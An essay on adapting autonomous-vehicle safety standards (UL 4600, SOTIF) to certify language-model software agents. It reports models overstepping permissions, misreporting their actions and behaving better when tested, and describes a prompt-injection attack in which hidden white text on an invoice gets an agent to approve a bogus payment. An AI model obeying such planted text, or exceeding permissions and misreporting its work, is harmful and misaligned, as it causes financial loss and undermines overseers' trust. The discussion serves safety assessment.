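# Autonomous-vehicle safety standards (UL 4600 and SOTIF) as models for certifying software agents

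## The vehicle standards, the software agent and the argument for borrowing

UL 4600 and ISO 21448 are safety standards for vehicles that drive themselves, wholly or in part. Manufacturers follow such standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. Unlike earlier vehicle standards, both address the risk that a machine acting on its own interpretation of its surroundings will hurt someone even though every part works as designed. ISO 21448, better known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers the causes of such harm and the measures against it. UL 4600 sets out what a manufacturer has to argue, and support with evidence, before claiming that a vehicle with no human driver is acceptably safe.

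Software agents use a language model to carry out tasks with tools, accounts and code. They can take many steps without a person approving each one and, like autonomous vehicles, they can do damage even when nothing in them has broken. The question is whether the method engineers developed for vehicles could support a certificate for an agent, meaning an outside body's formal statement that the agent is acceptably safe for a given use.

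### Malfunction, insufficiency and the missing driver

The vehicle standards build on an older one, ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For example, a short circuit in a car's electric power steering could pull the car hard to the left on a motorway. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 rate that event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause them, and how likely a typical driver is to prevent them. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, which sets how strict the development work has to be. A fault gets a D, the strictest level, if it could kill in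 most driving conditions and the driver could do little about it. The standard also sets requirements for individual pieces of software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls the standard fault-oriented and says its obligations include written safety requirements, verification of each software unit and tests of the embedded software.

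ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the text of ISO 21448, states and then drops the assumption behind all this work, that a car without faults is a safe car. Suppose an automatic emergency brake relies on a camera. On a winter afternoon, a pale trailer stands across the road with the low sun behind it. The recognition software classes the trailer as sky, and the car does not brake. The camera meets its specification and the software runs as written, but together they do not perform well enough in this light. The standard's term for this is a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification or in the system's performance, and it can cause harm although nothing has failed. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by such insufficiencies.

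Besides poor perception, ISO 21448's list of causes includes algorithms that handle variation in their input badly and decisions that surprise people nearby. ISO notes that these factors matter particularly in systems that use machine learning. The list also includes human misunderstanding, such as a driver believing that an assistance function is on when it is off, so the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes deliberate abuse and also cyberattacks, which a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, addresses.

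The border between malfunction and insufficiency is partly a matter of convention. ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults in the design rather than random breakdowns of a part. A second standard is justified because the remedies differ. A duplicate circuit helps against a short circuit, but the low sun would dazzle a second camera of the same make too. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) is a position paper from the security firm Trail of Bits that makes a related point about AI in general. It argues that failure-rate methods, which engineers developed for hardware parts that wear out or break at random, do not uncover the design problems that make software go wrong.

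UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL (originally Underwriters Laboratories), covers vehicles that operate with nobody at the wheel. UL Standards & Engagement, the UL body that maintains it, gives the example of a sensor covered in mud. A truck driver would notice, stop and wipe it. For a driverless truck, the manufacturer must decide in advance how the truck detects the mud, how it drives in the meantime, who cleans the sensor, and what evidence shows that these arrangements work. ISO 26262 would cover a sensor whose electronics had failed, and ISO 21448 would cover a working perception system that misjudges distances through a dirty lens. UL 4600 requires a single argument that covers both, along with everything else the truck's safety depends on, including the cleaning routine at the depot. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard's third edition, uses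 the term "item" instead of "vehicle" because infrastructure, services and support processes can also be part of the item.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. "We're standardizing the safety case," said Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard leaves the product itself to the manufacturer. It prescribes the topics that a safety case must address but, according to UL's summary, contains no pass-fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. It applies to items that run without human supervision from a well-defined initial state to a well-defined end state, though a passenger may influence the end state by naming a destination. On information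 security, it has only a general requirement for a security plan and some points specific to autonomous vehicles.

### How the standards came about and where they stand

UL published the first edition of UL 4600 on April 1, 2020. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) describes its scope as a general framework for autonomous systems, with light road vehicles as the concrete example. The second edition, published on March 15, 2022, revised several requirements, including those on the safety case, risk assessment and sensors. UL was also preparing a separate trucking standard at the time, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* reports that the committee dropped it after concluding that trucks and cars did not differ enough to need two documents. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023)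 describes how the third edition, published in March 2023, covered trucks by adding truck-specific examples. The third edition was still current in June 2026.

ISO 21448 began in 2019 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary type of ISO document, and became an international standard in June 2022. The 2022 text extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, from Level 1, where the system assists with steering or speed, to Level 5, where it drives without a human and without restriction to particular conditions. It also added a clause on what manufacturers must do once customers are using the function. ISO marked the standard for revision on October 14, 2025. By July 3, 2026, the second edition was a working draft, according to ISO, so the 2022 text remains in force for now. ISO 26262 is also being revised. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, an ISO draft for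 the third edition, goes to a twelve-week ballot on October 14, 2026, and its scope still excludes how well a fault-free system performs.

Two newer documents accompany these standards. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that use AI, chiefly machine learning. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on designing and testing systems at Levels 3 and 4, which do the driving themselves within set conditions. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient from Level 3 upwards, and that UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 together provide what is missing. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the work among the standards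 in much the same way, with UL 4600 supplying the overarching safety case.

Regulators have meanwhile taken up the safety case. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. The regulations require a manufacturer to present a safety case and run a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In the United States, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require a safety case from manufacturers of driverless trucks in interstate commerce. UL Standards & Engagement, which has an obvious interest in the matter, presents UL 4600 as the way to write one and says the delivery company Gatik already builds its safety case on the standard.

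### Software agents and two examples

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. A software agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or using accounts. The operator gives the model an instruction and a description of the available tools. The model then outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a web page or send an email. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model processes next. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or a preset limit ends it.

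The agent can do all this unattended. An operator can require approval at certain steps, such as before any payment, but each approval uses up some of the labour that the agent saves. The damage an unattended agent can do depends largely on its permissions. An agent with read access to a mailbox can misreport a message, and one that can also send from the mailbox can commit its owner to a contract. The car industry is also rapidly integrating general-purpose language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, appraises development frameworks that give these models control tasks in cars. It finds serious obstacles to using them where safety depends on real-time responses. Some, such as delay, are familiar engineering constraints that ISO 21448 covers. Others are specific to language models and fall under ISO/PAS 8800, including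 problems of alignment, the match between what a model does and what people want from it. Engineers have thus already assessed language models against the vehicle standards, but only as components of a vehicle whose task and surroundings were already specified.

Two imaginary agents, one narrow and one open-ended, illustrate the comparison. The narrow one, an invoice agent, works in a company's accounts department. It reads supplier emails, matches about 400 invoices a day to purchase orders and schedules payments of up to $5,000. If every invoice led to one payment at the limit, the agent would pay out $2 million in a day, so the company can calculate in advance the most it could wrongly pay out in a day. The agent could pay the wrong supplier, pay the same bill twice or pay a forgery, and an experienced bookkeeper could probably name most of the other ways it might go wrong.

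The general office agent has a browser, a command line (a window for typing instructions to the computer) and access to a user's accounts, and it takes any instruction the user types. In one morning it might book a flight, tidy a folder of contracts, answer a customer and change a web server's settings. Because it has no single job, it doesn't come with a payment limit or a list of suppliers. The same language model could run inside both agents, which differ in what the operator has connected the model to and in who decides the task.

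### The argument in eight premises

No one could certify either agent to UL 4600 as it stands, because UL describes the standard's subject as fully autonomous systems that move. Borrowing from it therefore means writing a new standard around its method. UL expected later standards to tailor UL 4600 to particular applications, and SOTIF is also being extended to other machines. ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, now a committee draft, applies SOTIF's principles to excavators and similar machines, but not to machines that keep learning after development. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends safety cases and scenario-based testing for warehouse and factory robots, though the recommendation carries less weight because UL Solutions sells such assessments. Adapting a standard from one moving machine to another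 is a smaller change than adapting it to software, so these examples only modestly support borrowing for software agents. Khlaaf went further in 2023, proposing to apply one concept from automated driving, the statement of the conditions a system is designed for, to AI systems generally.

Applying the vehicle standards to software agents also requires a broader definition of harm. In ISO 26262, harm means physical injury or damage to health, and an invoice agent that pays a fraudster causes neither. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing undesirable or harmful effects on a system's environment, and includes money among the things to protect. Under that definition, a wrong payment is a harm and the conditions that lead to it are hazards. The injury scale of ISO 26262 can't rank such harms, so somebody has to decide how a lost payment compares with a leaked medical file.

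Given this understanding of harm, the argument for borrowing is that the vehicle standards provide a disciplined way to justify trust in a machine that acts alone. So far as this method works, it works because eight conditions hold for vehicles and the people who assess them. If the same conditions hold for software agents, the method should work for agents too.

1. Assessors can judge a structured argument where no pass-fail test exists. No lap of a test track settles whether a driverless truck is safe on every road it will use, and no benchmark score settles whether an agent may pay suppliers. A safety case has to do what a test cannot.

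2. Agents do harm through the kind of insufficiency that SOTIF describes. An invoice agent that pays a well-made forgery would be the counterpart of the car that does not brake for the pale trailer. If agents did harm chiefly by crashing, ISO 26262 would be the better model.

3. The operator can bound the conditions of use, and the system can detect when it has left them. For vehicles these conditions bear the name operational design domain (ODD) and might comprise certain streets, in daylight, without snow. An agent would need a comparable statement about documents, websites, accounts and the people who write to it.

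4. The task is fixed enough for engineers to list its hazards. A driving system takes over the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time steering, speed control and watching of the road. Passengers choose where to go, but they do not get to redefine driving.

5. Testing can bound the remaining risk. After all safety measures are in place some risk is left over, which engineers call residual risk, and the developer needs evidence that it lies below a level someone has accepted.

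6. The system has a safe state to fall back to. A vehicle that cannot continue safely can bring itself to a stable stop, its minimal risk condition. The premise requires some equivalent for an agent halfway through a batch of payments.

7. The developer can keep the safety case valid as the system changes. Vehicles receive software updates and roads acquire new junctions; an agent's developer may get a new language model from a supplier, and the websites it uses change without notice.

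8. An assessor can judge the case, and a certificate then means something. This requires people with the competence, access and independence to find the holes in an argument that its author wants them to accept, and a certificate whose wording tells a buyer which agent, in which use, the assessor examined.

The premises depend on one another. Premise 5 is in doubt whenever premise 3 or premise 4 is, because engineers who cannot say where a system will operate (premise 3) or what it will be doing (premise 4) have no population of situations from which to draw their tests. Premise 6 is more independent, since an agent with no safe state could still have a sound list of hazards, though some of those hazards would have worse consequences. Premise 8 is subject to the weaknesses of all the others, because an assessor can attest only to what the case establishes. The verdict may also differ between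 agents, since a premise that holds for the invoice agent may fail for the general office agent.

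## The safety case: an argument in place of a pass-fail test

The safety case is decades older than the driverless car. The British nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and it has since spread to offshore installations, military aircraft, health care and high-rise buildings. Because an operator cannot test a reactor by waiting to see whether it melts down, the operator has to explain why a meltdown is unlikely enough, and an assessor has to judge the explanation. Premise 1 holds only if assessors can judge such explanations well enough for other people to rely on the result.

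UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56. The argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the defence standard confines a safety case to predetermined applications. Unlike the invoice agent, the general office agent has no predetermined application.

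### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck stops for a person standing in its lane". Evidence is material such as test results, measurements and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explained these terms to a mining-safety group as answers to three questions: what "safe" means, why the developer thinks the system is safe, and where the data is. Their company, Edge Case Research, worked with UL on the standard.

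Developers can easily skip the argument, because good evidence can seem sufficient without one. Feakins and colleagues found an example in a published template for AI models, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If the evidence were that a model failed a hundred hacking exercises, it would support the claim only if the exercises resemble real attacks, the model performed at its full ability, and users cannot give it better tools than the testers did. An assessor needs to see these assumptions written down, because any of them could be wrong.

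A full safety case starts with one top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is small enough for evidence to support. According to Mobility Engineering, Uber's self-driving unit, whose head of safety sat on the UL 4600 panel, used the top claim that its vehicles were sufficiently safe to be on public roads. One of the sub-claims in such a case is about perception, and UL 4600 is quite specific about the evidence for it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the draft on which the panel voted. To support the claim that perception works acceptably, a manufacturer had to report at least the false negative rate (real objects the system missed) and the false positive rate (objects it detected that were not there), but could choose how to run the tests. A manufacturer whose system missed one pedestrian in ten could meet the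 draft's requirement by reporting that rate, but would then have to argue that it was acceptable, and would probably fail.

### What UL 4600 requires and what it leaves open

The third edition is 291 pages long, and most of it is lists. Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are topics, conditions and pitfalls for the developer to consider. (These are unrelated to language-model prompts.) Koopman described the result to Mobility Engineering as a comprehensive list of "Did you think of that?" items. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre tread lying on fresh black asphalt.

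The prompt elements come in four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, one of the highly recommended elements is to add up all of an item's risks instead of accepting each one separately. Suppose a developer identifies twenty ways a vehicle could kill someone and accepts each because it should happen only once in ten million hours. Together they would kill someone every 500,000 hours, a rate the developer might not have accepted.

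Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, explains that a developer may leave out topics that do not apply to the vehicle. Leaving out an inconvenient topic requires more justification. UL (2023) states in the scope of the third edition that a developer who excludes a condition has to argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. UL's example is a vehicle that the manufacturer does not intend for snow. The safety case still has to cover snow, because unforecast snow can fall during a trip. The manufacturer might argue that the vehicle can still stop in its lane, and offer evidence that snow is so rare in the city where it operates that the extra risk from occasional stops in traffic is acceptable. Similarly, a manufacturer that excludes roads without lane markings has to explain how it will quickly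 find out when a crew has resurfaced a road but not yet painted it.

The standard is much less strict about how the work gets done. UL requires a hazard log, a running record of the hazards the developer has identified, but accepts any reasonable way of finding them. The case can include evidence of conformity with ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, as well as evidence based on other standards. UL describes the prompt lists as incomplete and expects design teams to add to them. According to UL, the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient for an acceptable case.

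Conformity to UL 4600 also doesn't establish how safe a vehicle is. The standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk after all mitigation "as defined by the safety case", so whoever writes the case decides what the word means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes how much latitude this gives the writer. The standard leaves others to decide both the acceptable level of risk and how to compare the severity of different kinds of loss. Two manufacturers could both conform while accepting very different death rates, and a reader would have to read their safety cases to find out. For both vehicles and software agents, an acceptance criterion has to come from outside the standard.

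UL Standards & Engagement says companies may use the standard as guidance instead of as a certification programme, and names two driverless-vehicle companies, Waymo and Aurora, that refer to it in their safety-case documents. A software company could also use the standard this way today, without formally conforming to it.

The lists of prompts fit light road vehicles best, and UL acknowledged in the first edition that it had not tried to write extensive prompts for anything else. Fratrik and Nneji's slides from October 2020 show that work on a separate drone standard, UL 4601, was due to start that autumn, alongside the truck standard that UL later dropped. The third edition includes truck examples, such as a truck that drives over a paved median to get round a blocked road and ends up facing oncoming traffic. It has no comparable set of examples for drones, though UL lists light drones among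 the products the standard covers. Fewer of the prompts apply to a drone than to a truck, because a drone has less in common with a car, and hardly any apply to a software agent.

### A fragment of a case for the invoice agent

Suppose the company that runs the invoice agent writes a safety case in this form. Its top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe to schedule payments of up to $5,000 to existing suppliers without human approval, based on invoices that arrive in the accounts mailbox. The finance director has defined "acceptably safe" as less than $500,000 a year in wrong payments.

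The first sub-claim is that the agent can pay only bank accounts on the company's approved supplier list. The argument is that the payment system enforces the list, so no mistake by the language model can bypass it. As evidence, the company supplies the payment system's settings, proof that the agent's login cannot edit the list, and a record of 50 attempts to pay unlisted accounts, all of which the system refused.

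The next claim is that the agent wrongly approves fewer than one invoice in 1,000. A wrong approval means paying a bill that matches no purchase order or that the company has already paid. At 400 invoices a day and 250 working days, the agent handles 100,000 invoices a year, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100 wrong payments, costing $500,000 at $5,000 each. The evidence is a trial on 10,000 archived invoices that bookkeepers had already checked. The agent wrongly approved three and wrongly held back 200. These figures correspond to the false negative and false positive rates of a vehicle's perception system. The false positives matter too, because they would give a clerk eight needless queries a day.

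The company's third sub-claim is that staff can usually stop a wrong payment before the money leaves. The agent schedules every payment two working days ahead, and a clerk compares the schedule with the record of goods received. To test this, auditors planted 40 wrong payments in the schedule over a month, and the clerk caught 34.

An assessor reading this notices that every invoice in the archive came from a supplier who expected a human reader. She creates a new invoice that matches no purchase order. She adds a sentence in white text on the white page, which the model can read but a bookkeeper can't see, stating that the finance department has already confirmed the order and no further check is necessary. The agent approves the invoice. The trial result is still accurate, but it no longer supports the sub-claim, because a fraudster who knows the trick can use it on every invoice. The fault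 was in the argument that the archive resembles the mail the agent will receive, and no one would have found it by looking at the trial's low error rate of three in 10,000.

This attack is a form of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions for the model inside material it was only supposed to read. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the behaviours that emerge only when developers test a system under realistic conditions. The company could have an ordinary program check the supplier, amount and order number against the purchase-order database before any payment goes out, whatever the model has concluded. The second sub-claim would then rest mainly on a program that engineers know how to test.

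Another objection is that the top claim can fail even when all three sub-claims are true. A fraudster writes to the accounts department as an existing supplier, announces a change of bank, and persuades a clerk to update the approved list. The agent pays only listed accounts, matches the invoice correctly, and sends the money to the fraudster. The clerk who checks the schedule sees a genuine bill for goods that arrived. The three sub-claims are therefore not enough to establish the top claim, and the company needs another about who may change the list and how they verify a request. UL 4600 would help the assessor find this gap because it counts support processes as part of the item, so the clerk who edits bank details belongs in this safety case just as the depot worker who cleans the sensors belongs in a truck's.

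The general office agent is harder to fit into this form. Its top claim would be something like "the agent is acceptably safe to do whatever the user types, using the user's accounts". The definition of a safety case requires a given application, but here the user supplies the application after the assessment. Some sub-claims would still work. For example, the developer could show that the agent's login cannot delete backups or transfer money, whatever the task. But the second sub-claim has no equivalent here, because there is no archive of everything a user might ask for, with the right answers. A safety case for the general office agent would therefore consist largely of things the agent cannot do.

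### Topics that drop out and hazards that are missing

Much of UL 4600 would be irrelevant to either agent. Neither has occupants, cargo handlers or tyres, and lightning matters to them only as it does to any computer. UL describes the standard's scope as including a farm field used as an overflow car park, with cows, hay bales and nobody directing traffic. A developer of office software could dismiss such items in one line.

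Other topics carry over almost unchanged. UL requires developers to consider misleading sensor data, biased training data, inaccurate simulations, defective tools, maintenance, updates and eventual retirement. If a supplier's email counts as sensor data for the invoice agent, a forged invoice is misleading sensor data, and the developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. But UL's prompts about sensor data come from experience with cameras and laser scanners, and they would not lead anyone to the white text on the assessor's invoice. A misleading image can make a car misjudge the road, but the car does not treat the image as an order. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text and may follow either.

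UL 4600's treatment of attackers widens this gap. The standard covers physical attacks, such as deliberate damage to a sensor, and foreseeable misuse and abuse, but not the details of information security. That division makes some sense for a truck, because its maker can use a separate cybersecurity standard and most of what it meets on the road isn't trying to attack it. The invoice agent, however, can expect messages from people trying to steal the money it handles, and these arrive in the same mailbox as everyone else's. A standard for agents that left the details of security to another document would omit one of the main causes of harm.

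Some hazards come from the agent itself. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model would press on with a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. A driverless car may choose the wrong lane, but it doesn't take control of a second car, and it has no reason to lie to its passenger about the route. An agent that misreports its actions also makes the safety case less reliable if the developer uses the agent's own reports as evidence.

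Test results also overstate how well a model will behave at work if the model behaves better when it detects a test. A car does not drive differently because engineers are watching, unless somebody has programmed it to. OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds beyond which the work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. UL 4600 covers biased test data in general terms, but a list for agents would need a prompt about this bias, probably at one of the higher grades.

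Human approval presents a different difficulty, because UL deliberately left the performance of human supervisors out of the standard. UL gives the example of a vehicle that is supposed to warn a qualified driver ten seconds before handing over control. The standard covers whether the vehicle hands over too early, say after three seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough for the driver to take over safely. This exclusion matters little for vehicles with nobody at the wheel. But many agents depend on somebody clicking "approve", and the third sub-claim for the invoice agent depends on a clerk staying attentive through hundreds of correct payments to find one wrong one. Someone adapting UL 4600 could take from it the requirement that the agent ask for approval when it is supposed to, but evidence that the approver actually reads the request would have to come from research on human attention.

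### Safety cases for AI models

AI researchers took up the safety case in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists sixteen kinds of argument that a developer might use and rates each on how soon a developer could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. Monitoring, testbeds and "externalized reasoning", in which a model works through a problem in text that people can read, rated highest overall. None of the sixteen received full marks on all three criteria. The paper is about preventing catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The invoice agent can pay out at most $2 million a day, so losing $1 billion would take at least 500 days, even if every payment were wrong.

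Later that year, Buhl and colleagues made a similar proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They left out downstream developers, which build products on someone else's model. The company with the invoice agent is a downstream developer, as are most companies that would want an agent certified.

The idea nonetheless spread quickly among governments and model developers. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety policies. One of the institute's templates uses an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that a model is harmless because it lacks the skill to do harm. This argument suits a hazard like help with cyberattacks, at least while models are poor at it.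 It is of little use for the invoice agent, because the company needs the agent to be able to pay people and the hazard is that it will use that ability wrongly.

Two later proposals are closer to what an agent would need. Habli and other safety engineers at the University of York published *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* in 2025. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The proposal places the model within a safety case for the whole system and its setting, which for the invoice agent would include the mailbox, the payment system and the clerk. In the second proposal, Lee and colleagues, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, classify claims, arguments and evidence by type and offer templates that a developer can fill in. Unlike Buhl and colleagues, they address the owners of AI systems that run on other companies' models.

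Lee and colleagues apply their method to a real system that a government uses to evaluate tenders, the bids companies submit for public contracts. Tender evaluation resembles the invoice agent's work in that a model reads documents from suppliers and the outcome decides who gets money. Unlike matching a payment to an order, however, choosing the best bid is a judgment on which experienced officials can disagree. For systems without a stable right answer, Lee and colleagues describe arguments by comparison, in which the developer tries to show that the system does no worse than the people or software it replaces.

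This kind of argument could be useful for agents if the developer chooses the comparison carefully. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, many of the existing arrangements used as baselines never had formal certification, so "no worse than before" may not mean very good. Averages can also hide how errors are distributed. Four bookkeepers with the same overall error rate as the agent will tend to make different mistakes on different days, whereas an agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout will probably misread every invoice from that supplier until someone notices.

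*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI posted on September 29, 2026, is the most explicit recent account of a model developer's plans. It followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post, which The Indian Express reports in some detail, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its recommendations include manual checks of training data, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and live monitoring that can pause a training run. Mowshowitz's list of the post's headings adds written dissents before a run begins, approval by named senior staff, and an account of the residual risk.

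Most of these are safeguards that a safety case could cite as evidence, but someone still has to argue that they are enough. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the post, doubted that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about the habit of listing risks, and a critic could raise the same worry about UL 4600, since any list omits hazards nobody thought of. UL at least tells developers that its lists are incomplete and makes them responsible for the rest.

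### Testing the finished model or designing it to be safe

Feakins and colleagues think that most AI safety cases so far have misunderstood the purpose of the method. They say the typical case justifies a model's release after the fact. The developer trains the model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and presents that finding as the argument. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Aerospace manufacturers also test their systems, but passing those tests would not be a sufficient safety case on its own.

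Under this proposal, developers would start with the hazards, try to eliminate each one, reduce the risk of those that remain, and record who accepted the remaining risk. One example it gives is a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The hazard begins with the training data, which contains too much text for the developer to remove all the dangerous information. Training the model on human ratings of its answers makes it less likely to pass that information on, but does not fully prevent it. Training it to reason about harmful requests reduces the risk further. Someone with the authority then has to accept the risk that is left or pay for more work. A reader of this kind of safety case can follow each decision from before training until the developer retires the model.

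Feakins and colleagues also object to limiting the subject to catastrophes. They ask whether a model's pursuit of the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars. The question matters for ordinary agents such as the invoice agent, which would have no hazards at all under that threshold.

The developers can partly answer the complaint that they look only at the moment of release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* covers whether a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's September post differs even more from what Feakins and colleagues describe, since it covers training and not deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases, demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and requires a safety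 review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from there to the public. These are the company's own claims, but they describe controls at several points in a model's life, so the complaint is weaker than it was in early 2026.

The developers could also defend their reliance on tests. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it. Lee and colleagues point out that developers of a large language model discover many of its capabilities only after training, because they train it on a simple objective such as predicting the next word and do not specify its behaviour line by line. Developers therefore cannot derive safety from the design alone and have to test the model to find out what it does. This is a good reason for tests to count for more in an AI safety case than in an aerospace one. Developers should still record which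 data they left out and why they chose one training method over another, and Feakins and colleagues seem to be right about that.

This advice is easier to follow for a company that builds an agent than for one that trains a model. The company with the invoice agent didn't choose the training data, but it set the agent's permissions. It removed one hazard before any test by not letting the agent edit the supplier list, and it reduced the risk of another by adding an ordinary program to check each order number. A safety case for the invoice agent could therefore resemble an aircraft's more closely than a language model's does, because much of the agent's safety depends on parts that engineers specified. The general office agent offers fewer opportunities to limit hazards through design, because it needs broad permissions to be useful.

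### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Safety engineers worried that safety cases could become a ritual long before anyone wrote one for a language model. They use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already made. The safety researcher Tim Kelly complained in 2008 of "safety case shelf-ware", cases that nobody opens again after approval. Part of the problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence in favour of what one already believes. Whoever writes a safety case knows from the start what the conclusion has to be, and usually works for the company that wants to sell the product.

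Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar objection to safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore criticising poor ones. This answers him only in part, because the pressure to reach a favourable conclusion exists in well-run companies too and affects which evidence people choose to gather.

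One possible remedy is a risk case, in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that its inventors meant the risk case to replace the safety case, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. That history warrants caution, but it doesn't show that combining the two would fail for software. The assessor who hid white text in an invoice in effect made a risk case with one document.

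UL 4600's main protection against bias is its lists, because people outside the company wrote them. The standard lists mud on a sensor, for example, so a manufacturer that would rather ignore the problem has to deal with it or argue that it does not matter. The panel of 31 experts that approved the first edition included insurers, academics, government officials and a consumer-safety group as well as manufacturers, so its members did not all want the same things left out. The standard also requires a check by an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the company. Manufacturers must also use safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that can show a claim to be false.

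These protections have limits. According to Koopman's guide, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim leads to its evidence, while experts from the development team judge the technical substance. Such an audit would catch a missing sub-claim about changes to bank details if the list included the topic. It might well pass the test on archived invoices, which was complete and traceable but whose results did not hold for later invoices. To catch that flaw, an assessor has to know how people attack language models and be able to try those attacks on the agent.

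Premise 1 holds for the invoice agent if someone writes lists for agents from the incidents that agents have caused, much as UL's panel drew on experience with vehicles, and if the assessor tests the arguments as well as tracing them. The assessor then has a specific claim to challenge and a known set of documents, accounts and people to examine. She could examine the general office agent's permissions in the same way, but beyond those she would have to judge an argument about tasks that no one has yet described.

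## Harm without malfunction: functional insufficiencies in agents

The invoice agent did not malfunction when it approved the assessor's invoice with the hidden white text. Premise 2 holds if ISO 21448's account of harm without malfunction in vehicles also fits agents closely enough that an engineer can use it to identify what to change.

### The definitions in ISO 21448

ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when certain conditions activate it. For example, a cruise control's specification might not fully define the following distance, so the car drives too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous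 behaviour in the same way, such as a sensor with too short a range or a computer that is too slow. Both definitions also cover shortcomings that leave a system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, certain foreseeable user mistakes.

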